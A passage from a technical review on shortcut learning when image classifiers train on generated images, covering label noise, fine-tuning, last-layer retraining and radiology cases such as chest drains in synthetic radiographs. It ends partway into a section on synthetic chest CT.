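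The defect that widens the gap may also raise ρ, just as the loss of rare images could in repeated retraining. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not measure shortcuts. Their evidence for the missing combinations also has weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, they discarded every generated image that a separate classifier labeled with less than 80% confidence, which probably removed some of the unusual images the generators had produced. On ImageNet, a standard estimate of how much of the real distribution a generator covers was almost the same for ADM (0.61) and StyleGAN-XL (0.58), yet the resulting classifiers differed by 12 points. Something other than coverage must have made StyleGAN-XL's images worse for training.

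### Newer generators made worse training images

One might expect the gap to close as generators improve. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports the opposite for 13 openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. The team generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with each model, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set. The table shows a selection, with accuracy on real test images and on new images from the same generator:

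| Source of training images | Release | Real test images | New generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Training on the same number of real images gave 73.0%. The decline was not steady, since Stable Diffusion 3 did better than the older Stable Diffusion XL, and Lumina 2 did better than FLUX-dev. The faster "turbo" version of Stable Diffusion XL, which needs only four denoising steps, did worse than the standard version, at 10.3%. The same downward trend appeared in object detection and segmentation, although in those tests another model, SAM3, drew the boxes and outlines used as correct answers.

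The paper's main explanation for the poor results is a lack of variety. Coverage here means the share of real images that have a generated image close by in the feature space of a CLIP model. It was low for many of the generators that gave poor results, and their images often crowded around a small part of the real distribution. The team then had a language model describe real training images and used the descriptions as prompts. This increased coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with class names as prompts. These gains are a best case, because someone who needs generated images often has few real ones to describe.

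A poor match between images and labels, which the paper also mentions, is unlikely to explain much of the decline for these classes. In the paper's measurements, newer generators followed prompts more closely on two standard tests, and classifiers trained on real images easily recognized the generated images.

A fall from 97.9% on generated images to 9.9% on real ones need not come from shortcut learning. A classifier that has only seen goldfish from the side, in the middle of the picture, has learned the core feature too narrowly and will miss many real goldfish whatever the background. The team did not compare aligned and conflicting images, so the result can't show whether a shortcut was involved.

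The lack of variety probably still affects shortcuts. In the paper's sample images, newer generators tend to place one clearly visible object in the centre, against a blurred or plain background. A classifier trained on such images is unlikely to learn to identify goldfish by the water around them, but the images also don't train it to ignore water. Using detailed descriptions of real photographs as prompts restores the backgrounds, and presumably also any correlation between objects and their surroundings.

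### Coarse cues survive better than fine ones

The same paper provides some evidence on which cues carry over from synthetic to real images. The team trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but not its texture or colour, and limited others to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which contain texture but almost no shape. The gap between synthetic and real training data was much smaller for shape than for texture. Detailed prompts improved the shape classifiers but hardly helped the texture classifiers.

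They also trained classifiers on real photographs that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had only compressed and re-expanded. Accuracy fell slightly, from 73.0% to 70.5%. It fell from 51.6% to 37.6% when the classifiers saw only the fine detail in each image, and from 64.5% to 63.1% when they saw only the coarse content. The loss was concentrated in the fine detail, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that artifacts added to real images hurt most when the classes differ in small parts.

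This is a problem for detecting pneumothorax, because if the generator slightly blurs both the lung edge and the drain, the drain is more likely to remain recognizable. Ciranni and colleagues' classifier learned a coarse cue, the Waterbirds backgrounds, from 64 × 64 generated images and could use it to sort real photographs despite the domain gap.

A domain gap hides a shortcut when the shortcut depends on fine detail. For example, blurred faces may have hidden gender from Chen and colleagues' models. In medical images, a small hospital marker might also disappear while a large tumour remained visible. The same generator could then hide one shortcut and strengthen another in the same dataset.

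### Background, context and texture

Few studies have measured how much models trained entirely on generated images rely on particular cues. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compares several such models with models trained on real images. One of its tests pastes objects cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, taken from images of either the same class or a random other class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to other-class backgrounds shows how much a misleading background affects the model.

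Another test uses photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, such as an airplane in a forest. The table gives accuracy on images with two unusual attributes as a percentage of accuracy on ordinary ones, so higher is better. The last column shows how often the model classified by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

| Model and training images | Same-class background | Other-class background | Drop (points) | Accuracy kept in unusual settings | Decisions by shape |
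|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, real | 87.0% | 81.4% | 5.7 | 38.7% | 21% |
| ResNet-50, generated | 44.4% | 35.8% | 8.5 | 44.5% | 19% |
| ViT-B, real | 87.5% | 79.6% | 7.9 | 49.7% | 34% |
| ViT-B, generated | 77.0% | 71.6% | 5.4 | 50.3% | 56% |
| CLIP, real | 83.1% | 77.2% | 5.9 | 63.1% | 47% |
| CLIP, generated | 71.2% | 65.8% | 5.3 | 54.4% | 58% |

ViT-B is a transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50. The results don't support a general claim in either direction. After training on generated images, ResNet-50 was more easily misled by backgrounds and ViT-B less so. In unusual settings, ResNet-50 kept more of its accuracy and CLIP kept less. (The paper's conclusion states that ViT-B did worse with generated images on everything except shape, which its own results for backgrounds and unusual settings contradict.)

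The ResNet-50 result comes closest to supporting the view that the domain gap weakens the core feature and leaves the model relying on the shortcut. A misleading background reduced this model's remaining accuracy by 19%, compared with 7% for the model trained on real images. The prompts for the synthetic training images had placed each class in randomly chosen kinds of scene, so weak recognition of the objects is a more likely cause than a copied link between object and background. However, the cut-and-paste procedure alone had already reduced the synthetic-trained model's accuracy from 66.4% on the original photographs to 44.4%, and the model may just have been bad at handling the odd edges that the procedure leaves.

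ViT-B's advantage also shrinks when the training sets are similar in size. It trained on 16 million generated images, while its counterpart trained on 1.2 million real ones. In a further comparison by Singh and colleagues, ViT-B's drop was about 5.4 points with 16 million generated images and 7.1 with one million, the latter less than a point better than with real images. With captions as prompts and one million images, the drop was about 8.5 points, slightly worse than with real images.

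Differences of this size may not come from using generated images. Singh and colleagues tested two CLIP models trained on similar numbers of real images, 400 million and 371 million, and the models' drops still differed by more than a point (5.9 and about 7.2 points).

The shift from texture to shape is much larger for ViT-B and CLIP, and Singh and colleagues suggest this is because generated images have too little variety in texture. That agrees with the damage to fine detail found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. Relying on shape usually helps a model recognize animals or vehicles, but it would hurt if the core feature were a texture, as in many tissue images, and the shortcut had a clear outline.

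Models trained on generated images were also more sensitive to blur, noise and compression. ResNet-50 kept 66% of its accuracy under these disturbances when trained on real images, but only 34% when trained on generated ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how clean generated images are. Noise in a real image would probably obscure a faint core feature first, so a model that relied on that feature in clean test images might fall back on the shortcut in degraded ones.

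### Wrong labels are not all alike

Label noise also affects shortcuts, in ways that depend on how the errors arise. Some errors, such as an annotator's slip, are unrelated to what the image shows. Others come from the source dataset, where the generator learned to associate a wrong label with a certain kind of image. The generator may also leave out the object the developer asked for, even though the image is still labeled with it.

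The running example, with 1,000 images per class and a ρ of 0.90, shows the difference. Suppose that the lung agrees with the label in every image until the errors come in. (All the figures are invented.)

| Error | The lung predicts the label | The drain predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Random flips of 10% of the labels | 90% | 82% |
| Half of the healthy patients with a drain wrongly labelled "pneumothorax" | 97.5% | 92.5% |
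| Generator draws no collapse in 30% of the pneumothorax images | 85% | 90% |

Random label flips make both cues less accurate, but the lung remains the better predictor. The drain's 82% accuracy combines the 81% of images where it matched the original label and the label stayed the same with the 1% where it didn't match and the label was flipped. Errors correlated with the drain make the lung a weaker predictor and the drain a stronger one. When the collapse is missing, the lung predicts the label in only 85% of the images while the drain still does so in 90%, so the drain, which is the shortcut, becomes the better predictor.

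The shortcut can become useful well before that point. If the generator omits the collapse equally often with and without a drain, 270 of the 300 pneumothorax images with a healthy-looking lung show a drain, compared with 100 of the images without pneumothorax. An image with a healthy-looking lung and a drain is then more likely to be labeled "pneumothorax" than not, so even a statistically optimal classifier would learn to predict it. In a hospital, that classifier would still find every visible collapse, but it would raise a false alarm for every patient with a drain and a healthy lung.

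An optimal classifier starts to use the drain once the generator omits the collapse in more than 11% of the pneumothorax images, even though the lung still predicts the label 94% of the time at that point. Random label flips don't have this effect. When 10% of labels are flipped, only 10 of the 100 images with a healthy lung and a drain are labeled "pneumothorax", so the drain adds nothing to what the lung shows.

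It is less clear how common each error is in practice. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives an example of source errors that follow a shortcut. It sorts ImageNet photographs by how strongly they show a class's spurious features, and looks for images with several objects, a frequent cause of wrong labels in ImageNet. Overall, 14% of the validation images contain more than one object. In classes where a strong spurious feature reduced accuracy by more than 20 points, the share was 42% among the images that showed the feature most strongly. The paper suggests this is because two classes can share a spurious feature. For example, a desk might appear with both keyboards and monitors. These are real photographs, but a generator trained on them would learn from the wrong labels as if they were correct.

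A classifier can introduce similar errors if it supplies the labels. LSGM cannot generate images of a requested class, so Wang and colleagues used an existing classifier to label its images. If a classifier that relied on drains labeled generated radiographs this way, its labels would match the presence of a drain almost perfectly.

Generated images of ordinary ImageNet classes seem to rarely lack the object they are meant to show, since classifiers trained on real images recognize most of them. But those classes are mostly large, familiar things like goldfish and backpacks, and a generator could leave out a small pneumothorax much more often. The omission would also be hard to notice, because the image would still look like a realistic radiograph.

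### Experiments on label noise and shortcuts

A brief search found no experiment that varies label noise and shortcut strength together in generated images. The closest experiments add random label errors to real images, and their results conflict.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that label noise makes models rely more on shortcuts. Their theory concerns linear classifiers with far more inputs than training examples, which can fit every label, including the wrong ones, by memorising individual images. Such a classifier can use the core feature and memorise the exceptions, or it can use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions to that. With n images and a share η of flipped labels, the shortcut leaves more exceptions, and the difference is

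n · (1 − ρ) · (1 − 2η)

In the running example, a model that relies on the drain must memorise more exceptions than one that relies on the lung: 200 more without noise and 160 more when 10% of labels are flipped, which matches the fall in the lung's lead from 10 points to 8. Training favours the solution with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut solution is likely to have smaller weights if the extra weight needed for the core feature exceeds the weight needed to memorise those additional exceptions. Noise lowers that threshold, so a model can rely on the drain even when the lung is the better predictor, if the lung is much harder to learn. More data raises the threshold, because the number of additional exceptions grows with n.

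In Qiao and Low's simulation, with ρ = 0.99, label noise increased errors on conflicting examples much more than on aligned ones. They then flipped 10% of the training labels in real datasets and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% on a version of Waterbirds, and from 71.7% to 65.4% on a version of CelebA. These falls are harder to interpret, because noise could have reduced accuracy in every group and the published comparison gives only the worst group's. Qiao and Low suspect that the problem is milder in practice than in theory, partly because pretrained networks need less training and so memorise less.

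Seo, Lee and Han found in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) that label noise can weaken a shortcut. When they predicted hair colour on CelebA with 20% of the labels wrong, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.9%, while average accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.8%. With 40% noise, worst-group accuracy was 60.6%, still higher than without noise. On Waterbirds, 10% noise raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 58.2%.

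The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Seo and colleagues drew new random label errors for every batch, while Qiao and Low chose the errors once at the start and kept them. In Seo and colleagues' setup, an image mislabelled in one round of training usually had the right label in the next, so the network could not memorise the error. The two teams also used different networks and training settings, and neither tested both kinds of noise side by side.

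A stored set of generated images resembles Qiao and Low's case, because the model sees the same wrong label each time it trains on a mislabelled image. A developer who generates new images throughout training and uses each one only once would be closer to the conditions of Seo and colleagues, since no single error would repeat often enough for the model to memorise it. But this would help only with random errors. If the generator keeps producing healthy lungs with drains when prompted for a pneumothorax, every new batch trains the model to label drains as pneumothorax.

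## Whether fine-tuning on real images removes an inherited shortcut

Developers often pretrain a model on many generated images and then fine-tune it on a few real ones. A hospital might pretrain a network on 50,000 generated radiographs and fine-tune it on 500 of its own. If the network learned to rely on chest drains in the generated images, fine-tuning on the real ones might remove this shortcut. The shortcut might also survive, because fine-tuning starts from the features the network has already learned and mostly changes those that cause errors on the new images.

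The two most detailed studies of this question seem to disagree. One team found that shortcuts often survive fine-tuning, while the other found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data remove most of the bias. Both teams pretrained their models on real photographs, some with an artificial cue added, so applying their results to generated images requires an inference. That inference is fairly safe for a visible object such as a drain, because fine-tuning works the same way wherever the pretraining images came from.

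### Why the fine-tuning images need to contain the cue

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a linear classifier how a shortcut can survive. The classifier multiplies an image's features x by weights w and converts the result into a probability, σ(w · x). After each image with label y (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none), training moves the weights against the gradient

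(σ(w · x) − y) · x

The term in brackets is the classifier's error. Suppose one entry of x is 1 if the radiograph shows a drain and 0 if it doesn't. If none of the fine-tuning images shows a drain, this entry is always 0, so the drain's weight never changes, however many images there are. A developer who removes every image with a drain from the fine-tuning set as a precaution would therefore preserve the shortcut.

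If some of the real images show drains, it is mainly those of patients without a pneumothorax that correct the shortcut. Suppose the pretrained classifier gives every patient with a drain a 95% probability of pneumothorax. The error is 0.95 for a healthy patient with a drain and −0.05 for a patient with both, so one healthy patient lowers the drain's weight as much as 19 patients with pneumothorax raise it. In the running example, nine out of ten patients with drains have a pneumothorax. If we ignore the evidence from the lung, the two effects balance when the classifier gives these patients a probability of 90%, so fine-tuning on such data would hardly weaken the shortcut. If half the patients with drains were healthy, the effects would balance at 50%, and the drain would no longer affect the prediction.

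Regularisation, such as weight decay, could also weaken an inherited shortcut. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the images give no information about it. Salman and colleagues used weight decay but did not vary it to measure its effect. In one of their tests, described below, fine-tuning took about 100 steps, and weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight by less than 0.1%. In another test, weight decay was 200 times as strong and the bias still remained.

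### Planted squares and natural cues

Salman and colleagues created a shortcut by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and adapted it to other datasets that contained no squares. They then added squares to the test images and counted how often a correct classification became wrong. A network pretrained on unmodified ImageNet served as the control.

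They adapted the networks in two ways. In one, they replaced the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and trained only the new layer. In the other, they trained the whole network. In both cases, the network pretrained on images with squares remained more sensitive to them than the control, though less so when the whole network was trained. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the square had little effect on most other architectures when the whole network was trained.

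Next, they spread squares evenly over all the classes of the fine-tuning data, so a square no longer predicted the class. Training the whole network on these images removed the shortcut, while training only the last layer did not remove it completely.

Putting squares on more of the dogs made the original network more sensitive to squares, but had no clear effect on how much sensitivity remained after fine-tuning. Some remained even when only a small share of the dogs had squares. However, the squares appeared only on dogs, so a square perfectly predicted a dog at every frequency. The experiment varied how common the cue was but not how reliably it predicted the label, and a change in ρ usually involves both. The results therefore don't show that it makes no difference whether a generator strengthens a shortcut it copies.

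The tests with natural cues were less encouraging. One used COCO photographs selected so that dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. A network trained on these photographs to tell dogs from cats was then fine-tuned on 485 new photographs of each animal, all without people. It was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture, even when fine-tuning updated all its layers.

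For another, they trained a network to classify CelebA faces as young or old. Of the 10,000 training faces, 4,000 showed young women and 4,000 old men, with only 1,000 in each of the other two groups, so ρ was 0.80. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces: only women in one version, 80% women in a second, and equal numbers of men and women in a third. Young and old faces were balanced within each gender every time. In all three versions, the network relied more on gender than a control pretrained on balanced data, whether they trained the last layer or all of it. (The paper's main text presents one plot as the result with equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix it shows the version with 80% women. The appendix covers all three.)

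Networks can also inherit shortcuts from ImageNet images that haven't been manipulated. Laying a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 test images pushed predictions towards one class in a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but not in a network trained only on CIFAR-10. Yellow circles, which are associated with tennis balls in ImageNet, had a similar effect. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the chain-link effect also appeared after fine-tuning on Food-101, which has 75,750. Fine-tuning on a large dataset evidently doesn't help much if the cue never appears in it.

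### Changing the correlation in the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They always trained all the layers of a ResNet-50. To find out when a bias carries over, they pretrained one network to recognize gender and three control networks to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images for 11 attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

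For 7 of the 11 attributes, the gender network was no more biased than the most biased control. It was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The network was more likely to inherit a bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to learn than gender. The second condition resembles the role of "availability" in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Pneumothorax would therefore probably be at risk too, because its lung edge is faint.

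More fine-tuning images reduced the effect of pretraining. The gender network and the control became equally biased at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. Both were still biased because the fine-tuning images had their own correlation with gender, which both networks learned. On a version of COCO chosen for its strong link between objects and gender, however, the difference between the two kinds of network grew when the number of images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that the correlation was so useful there that further training reinforced it.

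They then varied the correlation from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The percentage is the share of women among the images that show the attribute, so 50% means no correlation. In one version they selected 1,024 images to reach each correlation, and in the other they gave different weights to the images they already had. For eyebags, the test images stayed at 20%, so four in five of the people with eyebags were men. The table shows the gap in percentage points for MoCo, a widely used pretrained network.

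| Share of women among images with eyebags | New selection: AUC | New selection: gap | Reweighted: AUC | Reweighted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about 40% while barely lowering AUC, and moving to 40% nearly closed it but lowered AUC by three points. The true loss may be even smaller, because some of the lost AUC probably came from the shortcut. A network that uses gender to guess who has eyebags gets a higher AUC on test images in which the two are correlated. With only 128 fine-tuning images, reducing the gap took a larger change in the data.

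On COCO, with 5,000 images, the trend was less regular. But for chairs, raising the correlation from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2, while AUC stayed at 0.84.

These figures don't isolate the inherited part of the bias. MoCo learned general features from unlabelled photographs, not a link between eyebags and gender, and much of the gap probably came from the fine-tuning images. Comparing the gender network with the controls gives better evidence about inheritance. The table shows how to reduce the combined bias from pretraining and fine-tuning.

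Wang and Russakovsky also tested what happens when pretraining omits a kind of image, as a generator might omit pneumothoraces without drains. They combined two attributes into one class, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair", and pretrained on only one of the two. With 128 fine-tuning images, raising the missing attribute's share of the class from 10% to 30% made up for its absence from pretraining in 6 of 12 pairs. With 1,024 images, it did so in 8.

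### Why the results are compatible

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the different conclusions mainly to Salman and colleagues' freezing of layers. That accounts for the yellow squares spread over all the classes, which disappeared as a shortcut only when the whole network was trained. It doesn't account for the COCO and CelebA tests, in which the bias survived without any frozen layers. The contents of the fine-tuning data matter as well:

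| Shortcut | Fine-tuning images | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Various datasets, no squares | Survived | Survived, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over the classes | Partly survived | Removed |
| People beside dogs | 970, no people | Survived | Survived |
| Gender and age | 10,000, only women | Survived | Survived |
| Gender and age | 10,000, all four groups equal | Survived | Survived |
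| Gender and earrings or eyebags | Men and women, up to about 130,000 | Not tested | No longer depended on pretraining after about 512 to 4,096 images |

In three of the rows in which a shortcut survived training of the whole network, the shortcut could not cause errors on the fine-tuning images, because one set contained no squares, another no people and the third no men. The last row comes from Wang and Russakovsky, whose images included both men and women with and without the attribute. Whether the shortcut could cause errors during fine-tuning accounts for most of the disagreement.

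Gender still influenced the predictions after fine-tuning on the balanced faces, even though these included plenty of young men and old women and there were more than twice as many images as Wang and Russakovsky had needed for eyebags. This is possibly because Salman and colleagues kept the same task throughout. Their network had already learned to use gender as evidence of age, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognize gender but not to connect it with eyebags. Wang and Russakovsky also chose the learning rate and weight decay by validation loss, while Salman and colleagues used one setting and about 200 training steps, which may have been too few. Neither team tested these explanations.

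A developer who pretrains on generated radiographs and fine-tunes on real ones also keeps the same task, so the balanced faces may be the closer comparison. If so, a few thousand balanced images might be too few. Training the whole network on images that include healthy patients with drains and untreated patients without them still looks like the best available approach, but only a test on all four combinations of disease and drain can show whether it worked.

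### Retraining the last layer

Freezing most of the network and retraining only the last layer can also remove a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network on biased data as usual, then keep its features and fit a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This takes little compute, and a small balanced dataset can be enough because the last layer has so few weights to fit.

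Suppose the network passes two numbers to its last layer, L for signs of a collapsed lung and D for a drain, and the last layer computes 0.5L + 2D. On balanced data, D does not help predict the label, so a last layer retrained on that data gives D a weight close to zero and relies on L. Retraining fails if the network never learned to compute L, or if it passes on only a blend such as L + 2D, because the last layer cannot use the blend without also using D. Blending could be why retraining the last layer did not fully remove the yellow square shortcut, even though the fine-tuning images had squares in every class.

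The method therefore assumes that the model learned the core feature well enough during ordinary training but underused it. That was at least partly true of Kina and Petersen's DenseNet, which did much better on conflicting radiographs after recalibration. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

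Pretraining on generated images makes the assumption harder to meet, because the core feature has to work on real images as well. If the generator drew blurred lung edges, L might respond to them but not to the sharper edges on a real radiograph. A new last layer can't fix this, but training the whole network on real images might.

### Tests on medical images

Boland and colleagues instead use a small set of clean images to train a "teacher" network, then train a "student" on the larger dataset that contains the shortcut. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers of both networks predict the diagnosis from each layer's features. The student's loss penalizes label errors and any difference between its predictions and the teacher's, at these layers and at the output. If the student relied on a shortcut in its early layers, its predictions there would differ from the teacher's, which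 the loss penalizes.

One test used CheXpert radiographs with a small square in a fixed position on every pneumothorax image and on no others. The teacher had trained on 20% of the original images, without squares. At test time, squares were equally common in both classes. The gap in the table is the difference in the share of pneumothoraces detected with and without the square:

| Training | Gap | AUC |
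|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Teacher guides only the output | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Teacher guides five intermediate layers and the output | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary training on clean images | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Guiding only the network's output left most of the shortcut in place, which suggests that removing a shortcut often requires changes deeper in the network. A teacher trained on 5% of the data (56 images in a skin-lesion dataset) reduced the bias substantially, though less than a teacher trained on 20% did.

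The method worked less well on CheXpert when the shortcut was faint noise spread over the whole image. The gap fell from 1.00 to 0.38, compared with 0.13 for training on clean data. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroyed useful texture. Ordinary networks picked up the noise in their earliest layers but the squares only in later layers. These results may matter for generator traces, which are also faint patterns spread across an image.

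All of these shortcuts were artificial. In the tests on radiographs and skin lesions, the validation images were also free of the correlation, which helps in deciding when to stop training. On simulated brain scans without such a validation set, the method reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A developer with many generated images and a few carefully chosen real ones could adapt the method by training the teacher on the real images and the student on the generated ones. Boland and colleagues did not test this, and a domain gap could make the teacher's predictions on generated images unreliable.

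Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested a natural cue, the patient's sex. They selected CheXpert images so that sex predicted the diagnosis of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in 95% of cases, then tested on images with the correlation reversed. Their networks had separate features for diagnosis and sex. Müller and Berens compared rebalancing, which shows the network conflicting images more often, with several ways of keeping the two sets of features independent. One of these penalizes distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the features are independent.

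They also checked whether a simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis. It would be right about half the time by chance:

| Method | AUC, correlation reversed | Sex identified from diagnosis features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Both | 0.85 | 54% |

Rebalancing produced almost all of the improvement in AUC, while the penalty alone achieved little. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's emphasis on the data. But after rebalancing alone, sex was still fairly easy to identify from the diagnosis features. Such a network performs well, yet later fine-tuning on biased images could use the remaining information about sex. Combining rebalancing with the penalty removed most of that information and took three minutes of training instead of two. A method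 based on mutual information did about as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes.

Müller and Berens used rebalanced images to remove the shortcut in a single round of training that started from random weights. Their results therefore don't show whether such images would undo a shortcut that a network has already learned.

### Direct tests with generated images

The closest experiments with generated images tested whether a benefit of pretraining, rather than a shortcut, survives fine-tuning. Qraitem and colleagues pretrained on balanced generated images, and the benefit lasted through fine-tuning on biased real ones. A harmful effect could presumably last too. Qraitem and colleagues also warn that a network can relearn the bias from the real images, so they combine fine-tuning with methods such as group DRO.

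*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* tries to prevent relearning by freezing every layer except the last when training on the real images. The paper reports better results than with Qraitem and colleagues' procedure, but its method also adds a second loss that pulls images of the same class together, so freezing may not explain all of the improvement. Freezing preserves whatever the network learned in pretraining, which helps if the generated images were balanced but would also preserve an inherited shortcut. Balanced prompts don't rule out such a shortcut, because Stable Diffusion often drew water when the prompt asked for a waterbird on land.

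*Zero-Shot Distillation for Image Encoders* (2024) planted shortcuts in generated training images and tested the resulting networks on real ones. How much a network relied on the shortcuts depended on the training loss. A student network trained with a loss based on squared differences from its teacher reached 84.4%, about five points below the teacher, despite the shortcuts and the domain gap. The networks in these tests were not fine-tuned on real images.

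A short search found no experiment that pretrains a model on generated images with a known shortcut and then fine-tunes it on real images without that shortcut. Such an experiment could pretrain one network on generated radiographs with a ρ of 0.90 and another on generated radiographs with a ρ of 0.50. It could then fine-tune separate copies of each on real images with no drains, with drains balanced across the labels, or with the hospital's usual correlation between drains and labels. Any difference between the two networks after the same fine-tuning would be inherited from pretraining.

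Generator traces should behave differently from copied shortcuts. Real images contain no traces, so fine-tuning on them may leave the network's response to a trace unchanged, just as it may for a drain that never appears in the fine-tuning set. That response does no direct harm in a hospital, where the trace never appears either. The harm would come from what the network failed to learn about the lung while it could rely on the trace, and it would have to learn that from the real images.

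## What the evidence from radiology shows

Studies in radiology give good evidence that generators reproduce cues such as drains and catheters, but much weaker evidence about how these cues affect models trained on the generated scans. Most researchers who trained such models judged them by their overall accuracy on real scans, which can stay high even if a model relies on a shortcut.

### Drains, wires and catheters in generated radiographs

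In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* (2023), Han, Žigutytė and colleagues built DiffChest, a diffusion model that redraws a patient's radiograph as it might look with a different diagnosis. They trained it without labels on 497,215 radiographs from California, Massachusetts and Spain. An encoder summarises each image as 512 numbers, and a generator draws an image from those numbers. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict 193 findings from the same numbers, using 18,489 radiographs that physicians had labelled.

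To add a pneumothorax to a healthy radiograph, they shift z towards that finding and let the generator draw the result:

z* = z + 0.3 · w

Here w holds the classifier's weights for pneumothorax. Nobody specifies what the generator should add. If a drain appears along with the collapsed lung, the direction the classifier associates with pneumothorax also leads towards drains.

In the simplest case, a drain always shifts z by the same unit vector u. Adding a drain to an image then changes the classifier's score by w · u, and adding 0.3w to z changes its drain component by 0.3 · w · u. Both changes have the same sign, so a drain should appear only if the classifier treats drains as evidence of pneumothorax. But a real generator may also draw a drain because its training images rarely showed a collapsed lung without one, and we can't tell from the edited image which explanation is right.

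A radiologist examined the edited images for 11 findings and listed the objects and additional diseases that had appeared in them. For pneumothorax, the list contained drainage tubes and the wires that hold the breastbone together after surgery. Catheters and electrocardiogram cables appeared with other findings. Three radiologists then looked for the listed items in real radiographs with the same findings. They checked 303 images for signs of treatment and 159 for additional diseases. The table shows some of the results for signs of treatment:

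| Finding | Real radiographs checked | Radiographs with a listed item |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart valve | 30 | 30 |
| Heart failure | 30 | 24 |
| Pleural effusion | 30 | 12 |
| Lung metastasis | 30 | 6 |
| Pneumothorax | 30 | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 30 | 4 |

The readers agreed closely on signs of treatment but less well on additional diseases, for which Fleiss' kappa was as low as 0.36 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

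Han and colleagues conclude that DiffChest can identify confounders, the usual medical term for such misleading cues. The counts show that the items also appear in real images. But a drain is a shortcut only if it is more common with pneumothorax than without, and the published counts include no patients without the finding. Drains were also surprisingly rare, appearing in five of 30 pneumothorax cases (17%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 34%), whereas 63% to 80% of the pneumothoraces in the NIH collection had them. A cue can therefore show up in edited images even if it is fairly uncommon in the real images used to check it.

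Generators can also add diseases that nobody requested. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited 100 radiographs without abnormal findings, using a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on radiographs from a Boston hospital. They requested each of eight conditions separately, and two readers recorded the findings in the 800 resulting images. When they requested pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart. This is medically plausible, since heart failure often causes both. But the heart was also enlarged in 35 to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions, including hernia and lung mass.

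An enlarged heart could therefore become a shortcut for a disease that has little to do with the heart. Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia detector on 1,000 edited images, of which 400 show an enlarged heart, and 1,000 healthy images with normal hearts. The shortcut has a ρ of only 0.70, but every image with an enlarged heart in the training set is labeled "pneumonia".

It is less clear whether the generator strengthened these correlations. Cooke and colleagues found that some conditions occurred together more often than expected from the NIH collection. But the generator had learned from the Boston images, where those conditions may already have occurred together more often.

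### Nearly equal accuracy on chest CT

In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-Aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated CT slices could replace real ones for training a classifier to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage, usually a blood clot, in a lung artery. Their generator resembles DiffChest, with an encoder that reduces each slice to 512 numbers. They trained it without labels on 200,000 slices from the multi-institution RSNA collection.

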